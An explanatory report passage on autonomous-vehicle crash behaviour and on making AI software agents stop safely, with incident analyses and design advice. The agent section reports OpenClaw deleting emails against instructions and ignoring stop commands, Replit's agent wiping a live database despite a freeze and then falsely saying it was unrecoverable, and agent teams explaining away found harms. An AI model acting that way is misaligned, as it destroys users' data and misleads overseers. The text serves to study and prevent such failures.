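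That still leaves almost half of the real scenes unsafe, and the team retrained only one model. The test also scores only a single plan, whereas a car replans several times a second. A later plan might brake harder, but each plan that brakes too little uses up some of the remaining distance. The models ran without a separate automatic emergency brake, and these results are a good reason to keep one switched on.

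### What driving tests leave out

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, published in October 2026, tested a car that was allowed to keep driving and replanning in simulated city traffic. The car ran Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The team tested 14 kinds of situation, running each test case three times, and the system failed a situation if any run ended in a collision. Autoware.Universe passed 6 of the 14.

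Autoware.Universe hit no pedestrians on crosswalks in 50 test cases, but it hit them in 79% of runs in which they crossed elsewhere. It also collided in 71% of runs in which an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane.

In about 3,500 simulated laps, the car crashed an estimated once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. Some of the crashes happened because the car, which had priority, did not slow for a driver who was clearly not going to yield and reacted only once the other vehicle was in its path.

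The team gave the system the true positions of everything around it, so these results cover only its decisions. Cameras and laser scanners would add their own errors. The models in *ReactBench-AD* had to interpret images but could plan only once. A test of a complete car would need to include both interpreting images and replanning. The October assessment included a small test of this kind, in which a Tesla passed all ten cases on a test track. This is weak evidence, because a car that failed one case in five would still pass ten in a row about 11% of the time.

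*ReactBench-AD* and the tests of the 14 situations start at about the moment the hazard appears, so they cannot show whether the car should have been going more slowly beforehand. The simulated laps include the driving before a hazard, but a lap ends as soon as the car crashes. None of these tests shows what a car does after it hits someone.

### Braking when a crash is certain

A car that can no longer avoid a collision should usually still brake as hard as it can, because its energy depends on the square of its speed. Halving the speed leaves a quarter of the energy. When a car hits a pedestrian, it is so much heavier that it barely slows, and the pedestrian reaches roughly the car's speed in a fraction of a second. The energy this takes also grows with the square of the car's speed.

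In their extra training, Theodoridis and colleagues kept the scenes in which full braking would come too late to prevent a crash, so that the model would learn to slow down as much as possible anyway. Uber's software in Tempe, by contrast, withheld hard braking once braking could no longer prevent the crash.

### Santa Monica, 23 January 2026

At about 8:30 on a Friday morning, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked, hit her with its front right corner and stopped almost immediately. She walked to the kerb with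 minor injuries.

The NTSB gives no impact speed. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts it at under 6 mph (10 km/h) and estimates from a computer model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph (23 km/h), with more than five times the energy. If the Waymo car and the modeled driver both braked at 8 m/s², the difference in speed means the car started braking about a quarter of a second earlier.

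Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (2026) that the comparison starts too late. He points out that Waymo's model measures the response to a child who is already visible and leaves out whether the driver should have slowed before then. A careful driver at school drop-off time expects children to run out between cars. Koopman told Axios, in *Robot vs. human* (2026), that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

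By a rough calculation from Waymo's figures, the car would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been travelling at just under 16 mph. Braking equally hard over a given distance takes the same amount off the square of the speed, whatever the starting speed. Here it took off at least 17² − 6² = 253, and √253 is just under 16. The human driver in Waymo's model, who brakes later, would have stopped short of her from about 12 mph. Both results assume that she would have appeared at the same distance ahead.

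The car was well below the 25 mph limit on that stretch of road, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) before the point of impact. On this calculation, a car still doing 15 mph would not have hit her. Driving 200 metres at 12 mph instead of 17 takes 11 seconds longer, which is an acceptable delay outside a school in the morning.

Koopman asks whether the car drove as carefully as the situation required. The car had good evidence of that situation, because it had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. Waymo may still be right that most attentive drivers would have done worse, since many would have been going faster than 17 mph, but that comparison doesn't settle Koopman's question.

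Federal investigators are looking at the same point. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the agency's inquiry on 28 January, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency is examining whether the car was appropriately cautious, how the system is meant to behave around schools, including its adherence to speed limits, and how it responded after the impact. The NTSB's preliminary account, from March, gives no probable cause. Reuters mentioned the NHTSA inquiry in November 2026 without reporting a result.

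Another precaution is to keep the vehicles away. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that after Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses, school districts in Austin and Atlanta asked the company not to offer rides during pick-up and drop-off hours.

### Should a car ever choose what to hit?

In Santa Monica the car braked in its lane. A car that cannot stop in time could sometimes also steer, which might let it choose between two collisions. One position is that it should choose the one that does less harm overall. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety instead forbids a car to cause one accident to avoid another, even if the one it causes would be less severe.

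Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took a position between these in 2017. It put human life above animals and property, so a car should allow damage to things if that prevents an injury. It ruled out any choice between people based on personal features such as age or sex. It said that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general might be justifiable, but that the people who create the risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in it.

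Public opinion partly conflicts with that list. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million answers and appeared in *Nature* in 2018, people tended to prefer sparing the young over the old. The strength of this preference varied between countries, so a manufacturer that followed local opinion would sell cars that gave the same pedestrian different priority in different countries.

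Mobileye's objection, that software cannot reliably judge which accident is less serious, applies more to some choices than to others. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second is 20 metres from a pedestrian, with a row of parked cars beside its lane. If it brakes, it hits the pedestrian at about 9 metres per second. If it swerves, it hits the parked cars at a higher speed, because steering uses grip that braking needs. Assume that braking would seriously injure the pedestrian half the time and that swerving would seriously injure someone one time in ten. If a serious injury counts as a loss of 1,000 and the damaged cars as 10, the expected loss is 500 for braking and 110 for swerving. Braking would become the better option only if swerving seriously injured someone almost half the time, so the estimates could be quite wrong without changing the choice.

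If the parked cars were replaced by a second pedestrian with a 45% chance of serious injury, compared with 50% for the first, an error of just over five percentage points could reverse the choice. Uber's software in Tempe kept changing its label for the victim, and a program that chose what to hit based on such labels could have changed its choice several times before the crash.

The choice also comes up less often than the debate about it suggests. On the figures used earlier, when a car is travelling below about 47 km/h, it becomes too late to swerve clear before it becomes too late to stop. On most city streets, a car that can't stop in time therefore can't get around the obstacle either, and can only reduce its impact speed.

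This helps explain why most published rules avoid the question. UN Regulation No. 157 requires a car to avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another, and sets no order of preference among people it might hit. A rule that ranked people would be hard to test, and a manufacturer would have to defend in court a decision, made months earlier, to steer towards someone who was otherwise safe. These reasons are much weaker when the car could steer into an empty parked car or a fence instead. A ban on steering into such objects, as if they were people, gives up a real reduction in harm for the sake of simplicity. The German distinction between people and things therefore seems the better rule, provided the car detects with high confidence that the object is unoccupied.

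### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

How a driverless car responds after an impact also matters. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The human driver fled. Smart Cities Dive, citing the technical analysis that Cruise commissioned, reports that the robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h).

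The engineering firm Exponent's analysis found that the robotaxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Carrier Management (2024) reports that the robotaxi could not have predicted the first collision, and slowed only marginally before it hit her. Its left wheel ran over her, and it stopped.

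Exponent found that the car could have made an emergency stop and stayed there. Instead it drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h), dragging the woman underneath, because its software was trying to pull over to the kerb. She survived with serious injuries.

Three errors led to this, as Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises the findings:

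| What the software got wrong | What had happened |
|---|---|
| Where the impact was | It classified a frontal collision as one from the side |
| Where the woman was | Most of her body was outside the laser scanner's view, and although a camera showed her feet and lower legs until the final stop, the software did not track her |
| Where the car was | It was already in the lane next to the kerb, so it had no need to pull over |

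Cruise recalled the collision detection software in all 950 affected vehicles. According to its recall notice, which NHTSA quotes, the software could make a car pull over "instead of remaining stationary" after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it. Pulling over is sensible after a light sideways bump from another car, since it clears the lane, but the software also did it after a collision in which the car should have stayed where it was.

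According to Cruise, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging when it met officials the morning after the crash. Many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs, and the company cut 24% of its workforce (Koopman, 2024).

### Holding still after contact

The decision rule for doubtful warnings, p > F/(F + eL), also applies here. After a collision, p is the chance that someone is under the car or touching it, F is the loss from staying put needlessly, and eL is the further injury that staying put would prevent.

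A car stopped on a city street with its hazard lights on delays traffic and runs a small risk of being hit from behind. If F is 1 and eL is 500, the car should stay where it is when there is more than a 0.2% chance that someone is underneath. A car that has just hit something it cannot identify can hardly ever be 99.8% sure that no one is there. The Cruise car had even less reason to be sure, because it had been tracking a pedestrian directly before the impact and then lost her.

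The car's sensors did not resolve the uncertainty, because most of the woman's body was out of the laser scanner's view. If a car has tracked a person until impact, its software should assume that the person is still there until a sensor detects them somewhere else.

Staying put also requires less of the software, which only has to detect that the car has hit something. Pulling over was safe only if the software correctly assessed the impact, the woman and the car's position. If it got each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all three right only 86% of the time. After a crash, errors are more likely to occur together, because the same impact can misalign a sensor or hide a person from several sensors.

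The car should therefore brake to a standstill as quickly as it safely can, then stay there until somebody, or a sensor with a clear view, has located the person. UN Regulation No. 157 also requires a car that detects a collision to come to a standstill.

In Santa Monica, the Waymo car did much the same. It stopped in its lane, and a remote assistant called the emergency number. The assistant later directed the car to the kerb, after the girl had walked away from it. Her walking away was better evidence that she was clear of the car than a remote assistant's judgment would have been, because the assistant sees only what the car's cameras show and can misread it, as happened in Austin.

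Standing still is sometimes more dangerous than moving. On a motorway at night, F might be 50, because another vehicle could hit the stopped car at full speed. Staying would then be justified only if the chance that someone is underneath the car were more than about 9%. After a sideways collision with a truck, the chance is usually far lower if no pedestrian was in sight beforehand, so the car should drive to the hard shoulder. It should also move if it has stopped on a railway crossing or is on fire with passengers inside. If it must move although a person may be close, it should creep, head away from the person's last known position, and stop at any unexpected resistance.

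Another exception concerns rescuers. A stationary car may block the ambulance coming for the person it hit. If a wheel is resting on that person, somebody at the scene has to decide which way the car moves. Police and firefighters therefore need a quick way to move the car or keep it still. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that NHTSA wrote to developers on 8 July 2026 about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency services. Three weeks later the agency began its first revision of federal guidance on automated vehicles since 2017, and invited comments on how the vehicles should behave after a crash.

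## Stop messages and alerts to AI software agents

After a collision, a driverless car should stay where it is until someone has checked around it. It is harder to make an AI software agent stop and wait. These agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, such as editing files, sending messages or running commands. The last chance to avoid harm comes just before an irreversible step. For example, someone writing an email can delete the draft before it is sent, but afterward can only send another email to try to fix the problem.

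Software engineers can often extend the time in which a mistake can be undone. A mail program that keeps deleted messages in a trash folder for 30 days, for example, gives its user 30 more days to notice a mistake.

### When a stop message takes effect

An agent works in a loop. The model receives the conversation so far and writes a command. A surrounding program, the harness, runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. A stop message that arrives while the model is writing or a command is running can reach the model only at the next call.

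Some harnesses delay a stop message for longer. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which each agent has a queue of tasks and messages and returns to it only when the model has no more commands to run. In that design, a busy agent would finish its current job before the model received the message.

Suppose an agent is deleting 1,000 files in batches of 50. The model takes 6 seconds to write each command, and the computer takes 4 seconds to run it. The user sees that these are the wrong files and sends "stop". The table shows how many more files the agent deletes, depending on when the system acts on the message.

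| When the system acts on "stop" | Message arrives at 32 s, while the model is writing | Message arrives at 38 s, while a command is running |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent has finished the task | 850 | 825 |
| At the next call to the model | 50 | 25 |
| Before the harness runs each command | 0 | 25 |
| Before the command deletes each file | 0 | 1 at most |

The last two rows are cancellation checks, where ordinary code looks for a stop signal and quits if it finds one. They work whatever the model does, while the methods in the first two rows also need the model to respond correctly to the message. If the agent had deleted all 1,000 files with a single command, only the check before each file would have helped once that command was running.

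Stopping the agent does not stop work it has already handed to other systems. A remote server may still be running a job, emails may be waiting in an outbox, and another agent may have taken over part of the task. The harness needs a list of everything the agent has started so that it can cancel that work too.

### The OpenClaw inbox

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, reported losing control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue had told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had performed well for weeks on a test inbox, but on Yue's main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails. Stop commands from Yue's phone had no effect, so Yue ran to the computer hosting the agent and ended the program.

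The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes the deletion only as attempted. It also gives Yue's explanation that the agent lost the instruction during context compaction. A model can handle only a limited amount of text, so during compaction a harness replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. The explanation is plausible because a test inbox might never have produced enough text to trigger compaction, in which case weeks of good behaviour there would not have revealed the problem.

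Compaction explains the loss of the original instruction better than it explains why the later stop messages failed. The messages may have been waiting in a queue, or the model may have received them and kept deleting. Only a log of the run could show which happened. Better training would fix a model that ignored the messages, but it wouldn't help if they were stuck in a queue.

### The Replit database

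In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a service for building software with AI, deleted a live database despite a standing order not to change anything. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had given the order while using the agent to build an app. SaaStr says the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and called it "unacceptable" (Fortune, 2025).

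The freeze was only text in the conversation, and nothing prevented the agent's commands from changing the database. The app also used one database for both testing and live data, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Lemkin could not enforce a freeze afterwards either. The Register's report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), quotes his post complaining that the agent had broken the freeze again within seconds.

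It is less certain why the agent ran the command. When Lemkin questioned it, its output included the explanation that it had "panicked" after empty query results. A model generates such an explanation afterwards, so it is weak evidence of the cause. It is also unclear which instruction Lemkin meant in his much-quoted remark about giving one eleven times in capitals. SaaStr connects the remark with the freeze, but in The Register's report it follows a complaint about invented data.

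The agent's output also wrongly stated that nobody could restore the database, but Lemkin recovered the data with Replit's rollback function. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. After a failure, users should check their recovery options with a source other than the agent that caused it.

Replit then began giving each app separate databases for development and live use, and limited the agent to the development one by default. It also improved its restore function and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr expects the separation to prevent a repeat of the deletion, but doubts that the planning mode enforces a freeze. A single command can wipe a database almost instantly, so a stop message would probably have come too late, and restricting the agent's access beforehand gives better protection.

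### Making mistakes reversible

Stopping an agent can leave a change half finished. Suppose an agent is moving 500 customer records to a new database, copying each one and then deleting the original. If it stops after 300, neither database is complete. If it instead copies all 500 before deleting any originals, a stop during the copying leaves the old database intact.

Databases can also group changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the agent stops halfway through, the database discards the unfinished changes. A transaction can't recall an email or a payment to another company, so an agent should leave such steps until everything else has succeeded.

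Checkpoints protect against mistakes that a user notices later. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, each checkpoint saves the project's files, the conversation with the agent and any connected databases. A guide from the database company Neon also recommends saving the agent's state together with the database. If a user restored only the database, the agent's conversation would still list steps that the rollback had undone, and the agent might skip them.

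A rollback also erases good changes. If an online shop restores a 9:00 checkpoint because of a mistake at 9:40, it loses 40 minutes of orders unless it has recorded them elsewhere.

If a command cannot be rolled back, the harness can hold it until a person approves it. Yue had asked for confirmation, but only in an instruction to the model, which compaction could remove. A rule in the harness's own code would have survived. However, if an agent runs 400 commands a day and each approval takes 10 seconds, its user spends more than an hour a day approving them, and will probably soon do so without reading. If only eight of those commands are irreversible, asking about just those takes 80 seconds. But they are hard to recognise, because a harmless-looking script can contain a deletion.

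The last remedy is a stop that works outside the model, like the emergency stop on a machine. It should end the agent's program and cancel its credentials, the keys that give it access to other systems. Canceling the credentials also prevents other copies of the agent from starting new actions, though a server may still finish a command it has already accepted. Yue's computer had a stop of this kind, but it was out of reach. An agent that its user can instruct by phone needs a stop button on the phone too.

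### When stopping does harm

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that the models must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, and must stop autonomous work when their authorization expires. Companies that use the models cannot override these requirements. A Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, adds that Microsoft would count any violation of the code as a failure.

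Microsoft has not yet trained any model on the draft, and a revised version should guide development from 2027. A model can meet the requirement to respect interruptions only once it has received the message, so the harness still has to deliver it promptly.

The main objection to immediate stops is that a half-finished change can be worse than none. If an agent is updating the software on 20 servers and stops after 11, the two versions may not work together, and the service may fail for everyone. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, similarly asks Claude to raise its own concerns before starting a task if possible, because abandoning the task halfway can do more harm than finishing it or never starting.

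One of Microsoft's tests checks whether a model stops a file transfer without reversing the completed steps on its own initiative, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Reversing them would mean continuing to act after the stop, and the user may want to keep the files that have already arrived. A half-moved folder is a nuisance, but the user can then decide what to do with it.

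In the server example, it would be better to let the agent reach a safe point before stopping, but the model should not choose that point. A model that has misunderstood its task may also misjudge when it is safe to stop, and the OpenClaw agent might have treated an empty inbox as the safe point. Engineers can define safe points in advance and have the harness enforce them with a time limit. For example, the harness might give the agent 30 seconds to finish the current server before cutting it off. If the agent is deleting files, the harness should stop it at once, because every further step adds to the harm.

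### Teams of agents

Large tasks often go to several agents, and it can then be unclear which one should respond to an alert, as with the unaddressed "stop" at LaGuardia. Srinivasan and colleagues compared single agents with teams on the same tasks. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal.

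The agents were supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. Of the 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 of them, which brings the average to $1,445. The budget covers treatment for only 14. The safety score, the share of sepsis cases caught, therefore partly measures which goal the agents put first.

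Srinivasan and colleagues tested five Claude models alone and in teams, with about 30 runs for each model and set-up. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, who each wrote one part and could not contact one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, teams scored 59 percentage points lower than single agents. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A model's safety when working alone is therefore a poor guide to its safety in a team.

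Another model read the transcripts to find out what had gone wrong. In the sepsis task, teams tested the finished program on real data less often and were less likely to discover that it was missing patients. Teams that did discover the problem were less likely to fix it and more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Psychologists call this pattern diffusion of responsibility.

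The next table compares several set-ups with the basic team across all five models. The last column shows how much of each gain remains after accounting for whether any agent tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

| Set-up | Gain in sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
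| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any file. Most of the lead's benefit came from restoring the missing checks and repairs. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, hardly changed how often agents tested the program. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each programmer's own part more cautious. Each measure alone gave uneven results across models, and using both was the most reliable. The group chat's gain was not statistically significant, and having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

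The evidence that diffusion of responsibility causes the gap is weaker than the evidence that the gap exists. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. All the agents were Claude models, and in the recommender task the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

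None of the runs included a stop message or a deadline, so the results apply more directly to alerts than to stops. An alert that the combined program is failing should go to an agent with the authority to fix any part of it, because each programmer may otherwise leave the repair to the others. A stop message should go to every agent at once. If only the manager received it, the eight programmers would keep working until the manager passed it on, and each copy could then wait in another queue.
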